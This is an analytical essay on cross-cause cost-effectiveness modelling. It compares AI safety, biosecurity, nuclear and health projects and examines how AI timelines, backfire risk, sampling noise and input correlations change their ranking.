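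- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more resources each, so they have more children until the population recovers. The ratio is below 1.

Only the Malthusian model clearly supports the usual argument, but it describes modern societies poorly because birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. According to the paper, the model could become relevant again if AI leads to rapid growth that runs into limits on energy or land.

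Recovery is even less certain when a catastrophe destroys wealth along with people. Alexandrie contrasts a pandemic, which leaves buildings and machines standing, with an asteroid strike that destroys equal shares of the population and capital. If half the people and half the capital disappear, each survivor is about as rich as before and has no new economic reason to have more children, so the population stays half as large.

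Real projects rarely target catastrophes of only one size. The forum post *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* objects that pandemic preparedness reduces the risk of both mild epidemics and extinction. It concludes that this overlap narrows the differences between projects but doesn't show which should come first.

By the same reasoning, spending that isn't aimed at preventing extinction can rival work that is. Alexandrie and Eden combine a bed-net programme that saves a life for $5,000 with $40,000 of investment, roughly the world's average capital per person. This makes the whole economy slightly larger, and in the Barro-Becker model it stays larger for ever. Assuming 10²⁴ future lives, $100 spent this way adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ more, about a thousand times as many as in a published estimate for biosecurity.

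The comparison depends heavily on that biosecurity estimate, which implies that $1 billion reduces extinction risk by only about 0.00002 basis points. Clatterbuck reports a usual range of 0.1 to 10 basis points. For each $1 billion spent, the combined programme increases the future's value by the same proportion as reducing extinction risk by about 0.03 basis points. Extinction work in the usual range is therefore between 4 and 360 times better, even if the programme's effects last for ever. The number of future lives doesn't affect this comparison, because both projects increase the value of the same future by a fixed proportion.

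The paper doesn't claim that its programme is among the best available, and it calls the assumption that the Barro-Becker model holds indefinitely questionable. Any lasting limit on population, such as land on Earth or the number of reachable galaxies, would eventually erase the programme's effect. The argument still weakens the case for a ratio of 10²⁰ between extinction work and health work, because even a tiny chance that a health programme permanently enlarges the population gives it some of the same astronomical future value.

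## What a shorter timeline does to the results

Suppose someone expected advanced AI in a hundred years and now expects it in twenty. To update the model, they have to shorten the risk period and decide how much risk each year in it carries. With everything else unchanged, that decision can halve or double a project's value.

### One project and a shorter risk period

In Muñoz Morán's worked example, the annual risk is again 0.2229% for 100 years and 0.01% afterwards. Each year has the same value, and the model covers 10,000 years. (He describes this as a one in five chance of surviving the century, but his footnote shows that he means a one in five chance of dying out.) The future is then worth about 5,117 years of present-day value. A project that halves the risk for the next five years raises that to about 5,145, so the project is worth 28.6 years.

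If the risk period lasts only 20 years, the user can keep the annual risk at 0.2229%, and the total risk over the period falls from 20% to 4.4%. Or the user can keep the total at 20%, and the annual risk rises to 1.1095%, because

(1 − 0.011095)²⁰ ≈ 0.8.

The table gives the value, in years of present-day value, of halving the risk for five years and for fifty. The 28.6 is Muñoz Morán's result, and the other five figures are new calculations with his formula.

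| Risk period | Annual risk | Total risk | Risk halved for 5 years | Risk halved for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.2229% | 20% | 28.6 | 292 |
| 20 years, same annual risk | 0.2229% | 4.4% | 34 | 146 |
| 20 years, same total risk | 1.1095% | 20% | 144 | 607 |

With the same annual risk, the five-year project removes as much risk as before, since the next five years are unchanged. Its value rises a little because humanity no longer faces 80 more dangerous years afterwards, so surviving is worth about 18% more. The fifty-year project loses half its value because there is almost no risk left for it to reduce after year 20. Its last thirty years contribute only about 9 of the 146.

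If the risk period shrinks from a century to 20 years and the total risk stays the same, each year is five times as dangerous. The five-year project then covers a quarter of the danger instead of a twentieth, so it is worth five times as much. The fifty-year project covers all of the danger instead of half, so its value roughly doubles. It now raises the chance of getting through the risk period from 80% to 89.5%, instead of to 84.6%.

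How long a risk reduction lasts hardly matters when the same total risk is concentrated in an even shorter period. If the whole 20% fell within the next five years, halving the risk for five years would be worth about 604 years of present-day value, and halving it for fifty years would be worth about 617.

The right assumption depends on the danger. An earlier arrival of AI should lower the total risk from a state risk such as nuclear war without changing its annual rate. For the transition risk from AI, it should raise the annual rate without changing the total. A user who enters one figure for all dangers together therefore has to split it between state and transition risks.

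Suppose that AI and all other dangers each carry a 10.6% risk over the century, for a combined risk of 20%. If the risk period shrinks to 20 years, all of the AI risk falls within those years, but only about a fifth of the other risk does. The annual risk becomes about 0.67%. Halving it is worth about 94 years of present-day value if the reduction lasts five years and about 392 if it lasts fifty. Both figures are well above those for a century-long risk period, so on this split, a shorter timeline raises the value of work that reduces every danger at once. Most projects address only one danger, though, and a shorter timeline changes their value very unevenly.

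### Three projects and two arrival dates

The figures in this example are invented. Three projects cost the same, and each cuts the risk from its own source by 1% for up to 20 years. Pandemics carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and nuclear war a 0.05% risk, both until AI arrives and puts an end to them. AI carries a single 10% risk when it arrives, and the AI project's effect is in force at that moment. The cuts in extinction risk, in percentage points and ignoring compounding, are these:

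| Project | AI arrives in 30 years | AI arrives in 5 years | AI arrives in 5 years, AI project needs 10 years to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Nuclear war | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| AI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If AI arrives in 30 years, the pandemic project addresses 20 years of pandemic risk, which totals 2%, and removes a hundredth of it, or 0.02 percentage points. If AI arrives in five years, the project addresses only five years of risk and removes a quarter as much. The nuclear project's reduction also falls to a quarter. The AI project removes 0.1 percentage points in both cases, so its lead over the pandemic project grows from fivefold to twentyfold only because the pandemic project removes less risk.

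That result assumes that AI ends the other dangers. If pandemics and nuclear war stayed as likely after AI arrived, projects to prevent them would get the full 20 years whenever AI arrived, and the AI project's lead would stay at fivefold. Someone who thinks aligned AI would probably, but not certainly, prevent pandemics should expect a lead between the two.

The example also assumes the same 10% risk from AI at either date, but an early arrival would probably be more dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. The paper describes both numbers as very uncertain, and the linear decline is mostly for convenience. If the example uses these numbers, the risk is 45% if AI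 arrives in five years and 20% if it arrives in thirty. The AI project then removes 0.45 percentage points of risk with the early date, a ninetyfold lead over the pandemic project, and 0.20 points with the late date, a tenfold lead.

### When the work comes too late

Research often takes years to become usable. If the AI project in the example needs ten years and AI arrives in five, the project achieves nothing. The pandemic project then ranks first and the nuclear project second, even though AI is still by far the largest risk.

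Muñoz Morán's results don't account for this problem, which matters when the risk period is short. New calculations, again not from the paper, add a ten-year delay to the fifty-year project in the first example. With a century-long risk period, the delay barely reduces the project's value, which is still about 292 years of present-day value. With a 20-year period, the value falls from 146 to about 80 if the annual risk is the same as in the century-long case, and from 607 to about 302 if the total risk is the same.

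An AI project can also come too early, as when a law lapses before AI arrives. In the invented example, a 20-year effect that begins today ends in year 20, too early for an arrival in year 30. The same effect only just covers that arrival if it begins after ten years of preparation. A model that multiplies the AI risk by the proportion removed, without accounting for timing, can count the full benefit of a project whose effect ends before it is needed.

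The reversal in the five-year case also depends on treating the date as certain or nearly so. Suppose that AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in thirty. The slow AI project then removes an expected 0.05 points, half of 0.1, and the pandemic project removes 0.0125, the average of 0.005 and 0.02. The AI project is four times as good, even though it has no effect if AI arrives in five years. It falls behind only if the five-year date is more than about 94% likely, and few forecasters are that sure of any date.

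Unfinished research may also be worth something. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that future AI systems could take over research that people could not finish in time. People can direct those systems better if they already understand the line of research, so even partial progress on theory would help. He has in mind fields such as decision theory, which might otherwise need decades of human work.

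Commenters on his post objected that developers might keep most of their computing power for their own priorities, so somebody with influence would have to want the research finished. They also argued that an AI system that needs better alignment may not be a trustworthy alignment researcher, and that theory takes time from work that could help sooner. One commenter guessed that short timelines reduce the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten.

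Even that pessimistic guess would put the AI project ahead again in the example. A tenth of 0.1 is 0.01 percentage points, twice the pandemic project's 0.005, and the AI project would fall behind only if it were discounted more than twentyfold. But Nesov's argument requires a period when AI can do the research but is not yet dangerous enough to make that research useless. A model in which AI arrives on a single date has no such period, so its user would have to enter one date for AI that can do the research and a later one for the main danger.

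### Whether a dollar does more if AI comes soon

In the invented example, each project removes 1% of its risk whatever the date. People disagree about whether that is realistic. Their debate is about leverage, the amount of good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Leverage does not include the chance that the timeline is true, so a funder has to multiply leverage by that chance.

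Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor (22 January 2026), compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It accepts two reasons people often give for thinking that short timelines have more leverage, which are that fewer people will have worked on the problem and that the risk of AI taking over will be higher, but argues that these leave out a good deal.

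A longer timeline gives people who want to reduce the risk more time to recruit, train, save and understand the problem better. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year, which would multiply its resources by two to six over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. Progress after the automation of AI research would probably also be slower. That would give institutions more warning, and there might be a period when funders could pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research while people still control them. Money matters more with a longer timeline. If the deadline is the end of 2027, it is hard to see how anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before then.

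With a longer timeline, though, governments and other funders would also have more time to act, so an extra project would add less. In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Oscar Delaney gives further reasons to focus on shorter timelines. People can plan better for a near future that resembles the present, and someone who has prepared for an early date can switch to a later one more easily than the reverse. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may also expect most of the danger to be in scenarios where AI arrives unusually early. His reasons to focus on longer timelines include that some work, such as some international agreements, has to happen in sequence, and that junior people will have more influence later. He leans towards acting on a date at about the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which is earlier than the median, but calls the analysis very simplistic.

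The more original part of the Forethought note is its estimate of what success would be worth. Preventing an AI takeover is more valuable if the future that follows would be good, so the note multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of a future without a takeover. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated that value as a product of four probabilities. Each probability assumes no AI takeover and good outcomes in the table rows above it. The table lists Taylor's figure before MacAskill's.

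| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly all resources | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and bargain successfully | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

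Both think a future without a takeover is worth most if AI research is automated around 2035. If it is automated in 2027, they worry more that a few people could seize power during very rapid progress. If it is automated in 2045, they expect China to have more influence over AI, which they think makes a good outcome less likely. The bottom row of the table is the product of the printed factors. The note gives 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 figure, which doesn't match that product. This overstates how much higher her 2035 figure is than her 2045 figure, which is 93% using the note's number and about 75% using the factors.

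They estimate that an effort has to remove 29% to 54% more takeover risk in the 2027 world than in the 2035 world to do as much good. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve this, but they are less convinced that funders can. For work against takeover, they therefore favour dates two to ten years away, with direct work aimed at the earlier dates and donations at the later ones. For work that improves the future in other ways, they favour dates more than ten years away.

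This advice about donations bears most directly on a model of good done per $1,000, and it counts against assuming that a dollar for AI safety does more good if AI comes soon. But MacAskill and Taylor call several of their numbers "illegible guesses" and say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. Their 29% to 54% figures mostly don't change how AI, pandemic and nuclear projects rank within any one timeline, since all three protect the same future. The figures matter when a funder averages over several timelines, because most of the estimated benefit of a project that works best if AI comes early then comes from scenarios where success is worth less.

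### The danger of a longer wait

Forethought also gives a reason to prefer an early arrival of superintelligence. A later arrival would prolong the period before it, which may be unusually dangerous because early AI could make engineered pandemics easier to create and rival powers could fight over who gets superintelligence.

In the second row of the table, moving from 2027 to 2035 lowers the chance of avoiding these catastrophes by one percentage point in Taylor's estimate and one and a half in MacAskill's. Spread over eight years, that is roughly 0.13% and 0.19% a year, about the same as the 0.15% for pandemics and nuclear war together in the invented example. The comparison is loose because the two estimates include catastrophes that people survive and also reflect changes in how well prepared the world is.

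At that rate, the loss from waiting is small compared with the other changes in their table, as they acknowledge. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives an even lower figure. Using Toby Ord's estimates, the paper puts total state risk at about 0.003% a year, some 300 times less than its estimate of how much AI risk will fall, which is one percentage point a year. But it leaves engineered pandemics out of that total because it counts them and other new technologies as transition risks. Ord's figures for those add up to about 8% over the century, or nearly 0.09% a year if spread evenly. Including them makes the yearly fall in AI risk only about 11 times as large as the other risks. If alignment research lowered AI risk by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, that reduction and the other risks would nearly cancel.

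If AI arrives early, humanity may therefore be spared some danger, but a pandemic project will look less cost-effective in the model because it has fewer dangerous years in which to reduce risk. The exception is if early AI makes the remaining years more dangerous. For the pandemic project to match the AI project in the five-year case, with no delay for either, pandemic risk would have to be 2% a year, twenty times the rate in the example.

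## Which inputs decide the order of biosecurity, nuclear and AI projects

Someone who has settled on an AI timeline still has to choose between pandemic, nuclear and AI projects. The value of the long future has little effect on that choice because it largely cancels out when the projects are compared.

If a project can either reduce a danger or increase it by the same amount, its value per dollar is roughly

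((*g* − *b*) × *f* × *r* × *V* + *D*) / *C*.

*g* is the chance that the project helps, *b* is the chance that it backfires, *f* is the share of the danger that it removes or adds, and *r* is the risk of extinction from that danger in the years the project covers. As before, *V* is the value of surviving and *C* is the cost. *D* is the expected benefit from preventing catastrophes that humanity survives. Lead time and persistence affect *r*, so they can change the order of the projects. In the invented example with three projects, a ten-year delay moved the AI project from first place to last.

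### When billions die but humanity survives

The horizon affects the order mainly through *D*, and nuclear war is the clearest example. Shulman and Thornley collect published risk estimates and rely mostly on Toby Ord's. For the next hundred years, Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10%, from engineered pandemics at 3% and from nuclear war at 0.1%. But he gives a full-scale nuclear war about a 5% chance, and Shulman and Thornley assume it would kill at least five billion people. On these figures, nuclear war is a hundredth as likely as AI to cause an existential catastrophe, but half as likely to kill billions.

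The table applies those estimates to three projects that each remove 1% of one danger. It assumes a population of 8 billion, forty years of life lost per death, and full recovery from any nuclear war that is not an existential catastrophe. It also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. The results are in millions of life-years.

| What the model counts | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
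|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 320 | 96 | 101 |
| 150 years | 1,200 | 360 | 110 |
| 1,000 years | 8,000 | 2,400 | 178 |
| 100,000 years | 800,000 | 240,000 | 8,100 |

The AI project's lead over the nuclear project grows from about threefold to almost a hundredfold as the horizon lengthens. The nuclear project beats the pandemic project only if the model counts only people alive now, and then by a tiny margin. The pandemic column leaves out pandemics that humanity survives. In a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100 and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. An extra 8% chance of a billion deaths would add 32 million life-years to every figure in the pandemic column, enough to put that project back ahead of the nuclear one.

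A different estimate of nuclear risk can put the nuclear project first. Shulman and Thornley also cite Luisa Rodriguez, who combined expert forecasts to estimate a 0.38% annual chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, or about 32% over a century. If each such war killed five billion people, the nuclear project would be worth about 635 million life-years to people alive now, twice as much as the AI project. With a 150-year horizon, the AI project would be ahead again.

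### Results from the CCM's default projects

Soon after the CCM launched, a user tried its default projects and recorded these results. The last column gives the lowest figure under the CCM's alternative weightings, several of which penalise risk.

| Project | Chance of no effect (input) | Simulations with no effect | Average DALYs averted per $1,000 | Lowest weighted figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
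| AI misalignment megaproject | 97.3% | over 99.6% | 154 | −56 |
| Portfolio of biosecurity projects | 60% | over 99.9% | 132 | 0 |
| Nanotechnology safety megaproject | 90% | over 99.9% | 73 | −10 |

The same user got 1.7 for cash transfers, 21 for a charity that just meets GiveWell's bar for funding, and 719 for chicken welfare campaigns. The list included no nuclear project.

The AI project has the highest average but also the lowest figure in the last column, so a funder who strongly dislikes risk might reverse the order. The averages are also too noisy to rank the top two projects. If fewer than 0.1% of simulations showed an effect, the biosecurity average came from fewer than 150 of the 150,000 samples. If there were exactly 150 effects, all the same size and 70% of them good, as the default inputs specify, chance alone would typically move the average by about 20%. That is more than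 the gap between the top two averages, 132 and 154. The true error is larger because the effects vary widely in size.

A commenter on the launch post was surprised that the cost-effectiveness of a project against natural disasters was in the same order of magnitude as that of both the CCM's AI projects. Rethink Priorities pointed to the smaller disasters such a project prevents, and suggested that people who rank AI far higher are probably considering a longer time horizon.

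That can't be the whole explanation. By Ord's estimates, natural existential risk is a thousandth of the risk from AI. For the two to be within a factor of ten over a thousand years, smaller natural disasters would have to kill an expected two billion people this century. The defaults presumably also assume either that AI risk is lower than Ord estimates or that a dollar removes a much smaller share of it.

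Another commenter thought the defaults rated AI projects too low. The small AI project lowers existential risk by 0.0001 to 0.0055 percentage points. The megaproject has only about a 3% chance of success. Taking this into account, the commenter calculated that it reduces existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%, at a cost of $8 billion to $20 billion.

If that means 0.6 percentage points, the megaproject removes 3 to 7.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion, well within the range Clatterbuck reports for effective projects. But with 8 billion people and a thousand-year horizon, it would avert about 2,400 to 6,000 DALYs per $1,000, far more than the recorded 154. The figures are more consistent if the project removes 0.6% of an existing risk of about 5%, which would give 120 to 300 DALYs per $1,000.

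The team defended the low chance of success by arguing that alignment may be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or easy enough that the money isn't needed. If it is difficult but solvable, someone still has to get developers to adopt the solution. These are reasonable grounds for a low figure, but not for choosing 3% over 10%, and using 10% would more than triple the result.

The user who recorded the results called the inputs for extinction projects placeholders and gave them little weight. But they had expected a project on that scale to have some effect in more than 10% of possible worlds, and took the CCM's output as a sign that this intuition was wrong. The team had already accepted the criticism that users would adopt its defaults, and even this careful user did so despite the warnings. The team also said the defaults were its members' best guesses and that its process for choosing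 them "wasn't always principled or systematic".

### The chance of making things worse

By default, Rethink Priorities gives AI projects a substantial chance of backfiring. One commenter noticed that the AI megaproject was more likely to fail than the small AI project but no more likely to do harm if it failed. The commenter expected a bigger project to be less likely to do nothing, and more likely both to succeed and to backfire. The team agreed and said it would probably revise some of the template projects.

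That revision might not make the megaproject look better. By default, the project has a 2.7% chance of having an effect, and the effect is good 70% of the time. If good and bad effects are the same size, the net chance of doing good is 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3), or about 1.1%. Suppose a more realistic version has a 10% chance of having an effect, but the effect is good only 55% of the time. The net chance is then 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 1%, so the project's expected value is slightly lower even though it is almost four times as likely to have an effect.

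A difference in the odds of backfiring can also outweigh a large difference in the size of the risks. Suppose an AI project and a pandemic project remove the same share of their risks when they work, and add the same share when they backfire. If 60% of the AI project's effects are good and 40% are bad, its net benefit is proportional to a fifth of a 10% risk, or 2 percentage points. If 90% of the pandemic project's effects are good and 10% are bad, its net benefit is proportional to four fifths of a 3% risk, or 2.4 points. At equal cost, the pandemic project then ranks higher, although the risk it addresses is less than a third as large.

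### Why the averages changed sign

With a long horizon, the CCM's averages for extinction projects swing between positive and negative, partly because so few samples are decisive. One commenter guessed that a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. At that rate, about 22% of runs of 150,000 samples would contain no decisive sample, 33% would contain one, and the rest would contain more.

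The decisive cases also differ enormously in value, mainly because the speed of settlement varies. The largest case therefore tends to outweigh all the others combined, and if the project backfires in that case, the average is negative. A member of the team estimated that if a project backfires in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of runs will have a negative average.

The commenter suggested calculating the change in extinction risk separately, without sampling, and using all 150,000 samples to estimate the value of survival. The sign of the result would then depend on whether the project is more likely to help than to harm, as it should. But this works only if the value of survival is unrelated to whether the project backfires.

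A model run with too few samples can also leave out the long-run future entirely. One user could not get the estimate for the small biosecurity project above about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000, even after setting the speed of settlement to 90% of the speed of light, the length of the future to 100 million years and the annual risk in the last era to one in 100 million. The team explained that this project's settings make a catastrophe fairly likely but extinction unlikely, so the user's samples probably included catastrophes but no extinctions. When the team raised the chance of extinction, the results became very large.

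Another commenter worried about comparisons between projects, because the software seemed to draw separate values for each project, even for inputs the projects share. Suppose that project A removes twice as much risk as project B, and that the future is equally likely to be worth 1 unit or 1,000. A is better in either case. But if the software draws the future's value separately for each project, B will look better a quarter of the time, when the software draws 1,000 for B and 1 for A. The average results are still correct, but a user would be far less sure than they should be about which project is better.

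### What a dollar removes

Two cost-effectiveness estimates for work on the same danger can differ by more than estimates for different dangers. The research organisation CEARCH estimated that lobbying for the abolition of nuclear weapons averts 248 DALYs per $100,000, which made it about 40% as cost-effective as a top GiveWell charity. Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths in possible wars between NATO and Russia, the United States and China, and India and Pakistan. In a later spreadsheet, *Marginal Expected Value of Lobbying for Arsenal Limitation to Mitigate Nuclear War*, CEARCH estimated that lobbying for limits on the size of arsenals averts 3,341,695 DALYs per $100,000, about 13,500 times as much.

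CEARCH expects the higher figure to fall with deeper research, partly because its earlier estimates have usually done so. It also cites the optimiser's curse, in which researchers who pick the project with the highest estimate tend to pick one that has been overestimated. That warning seems wise for an estimate more than 5,000 times that of a top charity. Converted to the CCM's unit, the two estimates are about 2.5 and 33,400 DALYs per $1,000. The first is far below the CCM's default results for AI and biosecurity and the second is far above them, so the place of nuclear work in the order depends on which estimate is used.

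### Food after a nuclear war, or AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares a nuclear project with AI safety without putting a value on the future. The nuclear project is research and planning for resilient foods, which people could still produce if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Examples are mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The paper measures both projects by the share of humanity's long-term potential that a dollar preserves, so *V* cancels.

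The model has two versions. In one, Denkenberger chose the inputs and used a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. The most important averages are these:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Annual chance of a sudden 10% fall in food production | 3% | 0.9% |
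| Long-term potential lost after such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the loss from nuclear war that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Years for which preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

Both versions use the same inputs for AI safety, which imply that humanity will lose about 5% of its long-term potential over the next century because of AI. About 500 safety researchers are working by the time dangerous systems arrive, and doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. An extra researcher costs $6 million over a career.

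The results show how many times as cost-effective resilient foods are as AI safety, with the model's confidence that they are better at all:

| Money for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
| Average dollar of the programme | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

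The lead shrinks because the model assumes that the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. Less than $1 million had gone directly to resilient foods, while the authors expected AI safety to receive about $3 billion. Much of the case for resilient foods therefore comes from how little money they had received.

Denkenberger and colleagues trust the confidence figures more than the ratios, which are sensitive to extreme samples. The ratios are also hard to reproduce. Multiplying the average inputs gives about 275 and 75 for the average dollar, instead of 20 and 10. This may be because the model draws the number of AI safety researchers from a normal distribution that extends close to zero. In samples with almost no researchers, adding one looks extremely valuable, which would raise the average for AI safety.

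The model has no arrival date for advanced AI. It counts AI risk over a hundred years but gives resilient foods a shorter useful life, partly because AI would either destroy humanity or provide far better ways to survive a loss of sunlight. A user who expects AI in five years could shorten that useful life to five years, which, if nothing else changed, would cut the benefit of resilient foods to a quarter of its original value in the survey version and a fifteenth in Sandberg's. The 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would then be 1.5 times as cost-effective as AI safety in the survey version but only about a quarter as cost-effective in Sandberg's. The next dollar spent on them would still be about 100 times as cost-effective as AI safety in the survey version and about 7 times in Sandberg's. The estimate for AI safety should change too, because a researcher hired today would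 have only five years to contribute.

The assumed damage from nuclear war matters at least as much as the AI timeline. If the annual chance of war stayed constant, the survey version would imply an expected loss of about 19% of humanity's potential over a century, and Sandberg's version about 2.8%. Ord's figure is 0.1%. Using it in Sandberg's version would divide the benefit of resilient foods by 28. The next dollar spent on resilient foods would then do only about 3.6 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, and the 100 millionth dollar would do about a seventh as much.

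The survey is weak evidence for the higher figure. Only eight of the 32 researchers replied, and four of those were affiliated with ALLFED, the organisation that ran the survey and researches resilient foods. The authors acknowledge that this could bias the answers in favour of such foods.

They also tested how easily the result could change. AI safety beat the next dollar for resilient foods only when they set three inputs to pessimistic values in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. But they varied only the inputs for resilient foods. AI safety would be about six times as valuable if the AI risk were raised to Ord's 10% and the share of bad outcomes averted to the top of their range, also 10%. The 100 millionth dollar for resilient foods would then no longer beat AI safety in either version, though the next dollar would still be well ahead.

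In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues make a similar comparison for disasters that shut down industry. They are 50% to 88% confident that spending about $40 million on preparation is more cost-effective than AI safety. Even so, they consider AI safety more important and think it should get more money in total. Both can be true because the next few million dollars can do the most good in a small, neglected field even if the next few billion would do more elsewhere.

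### When AI progress moves several inputs

Denkenberger and colleagues also treat nuclear war and AI as independent. They acknowledge that a nuclear war could prevent advanced AI from ever being built, and that a better model would connect the two. Rapid AI progress could in turn make nuclear war and engineered pandemics more likely.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in Open Philanthropy's essay contest, estimates the size of that connection. It starts from forecasts that imply a 26% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. It divides this probability among scenarios according to how intensely developers compete, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the systems are aligned. The result is a 5.7% chance of existential catastrophe from people losing control of AI, and a 6.0% chance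 from other AI-related causes, such as AI-assisted pandemics and nuclear war.

These are single guesses without ranges, and the even split depends on dozens of judgements about the scenarios. But if the split is roughly right, a cross-cause model needs a rule for where to count the second half. If half of the 6.0% came from engineered pandemics, that would be a 3% risk, as large as Ord's estimate for all engineered pandemics this century. An earlier AI date would then make biosecurity more urgent, and a user who changed only the AI risk would miss this.

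Drawing inputs independently can also change the order of projects, even when each input is correct on its own. Suppose AI is equally likely to come early or late. If it comes early, the AI risk is 20% and a project removes 0.5% of it. If it comes late, the risk is 5% and the project removes 2% of it. The project removes 0.1 percentage points either way. A model that draws the risk and the share removed separately would multiply their averages, 12.5% and 1.25%, and get about 0.16 points. A pandemic project that removes 0.13 points would then wrongly rank second.

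The independent calculation can also undervalue the AI project. If the project removes 2% of the risk when AI comes early and 0.5% when it comes late, the correct average is about 0.21 points, but the independent calculation still gives 0.16.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that missing correlations could reverse the CCM's rankings. For example, evidence that shrimp have rich experiences might also make digital minds seem more likely, raising the value of both shrimp welfare and AI safety. To limit the problem, the team derives some inputs from others. It says that without a specific correlation to add, independence may be the best available assumption. That is reasonable for shrimp and digital minds, but an AI timeline does suggest specific correlations. Users can partly correct for them by running the CCM once for an early date and once for a late one, with consistent inputs in each, and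 averaging the results.

### What the comparison leaves out

A model that counts only extinction probably ranks AI projects lower than one that counts all existential risks. If there is a 10% chance that AI permanently takes power from humanity and a 1% chance that it kills everyone, an extinction-only model counts a tenth of the danger. AI would then rank below pandemics with a 3% extinction risk. The CCM leaves out takeovers that people survive. One commenter pointed out that it also used "existential risk" and "extinction" interchangeably, so a user could easily enter a figure for one as the other.

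A user can partly correct this by entering a takeover as a fraction of an extinction. If a takeover would destroy 80% of the future's value, a 9% chance of a takeover that people survive counts as a 7.2% risk of extinction. Adding the 1% chance that AI kills everyone gives 8.2%. This adjustment accounts for the long-run loss but overstates deaths in the takeover itself. Nuclear projects need a similar adjustment, because a war might leave survivors who never rebuild or who live under a permanent dictatorship. Most of the long-term loss in the resilient-foods paper probably comes from outcomes like these, which the CCM would count only as deaths in the war.

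The CCM also leaves out the long-run effects of health and animal welfare work. One commenter wanted it to include a donation's effects over the next 20 to 50 years, and cited an estimate that each dollar given in cash adds $2.50 to the local economy. The team replied that it had modelled the benefits people usually credit to each kind of work. Side effects are hard to estimate, and choosing which to include could determine the result. Projects to prevent extinction have side effects too, since human survival affects farmed animals.

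Another commenter suggested that economic growth might affect AI risk. If it does, leaving out side effects could change the order of the three extinction causes. A health programme that sped up economic growth, or a pandemic project that prevented a long recession, would then slightly raise or lower the risk from AI, though nobody in the discussion could say which.
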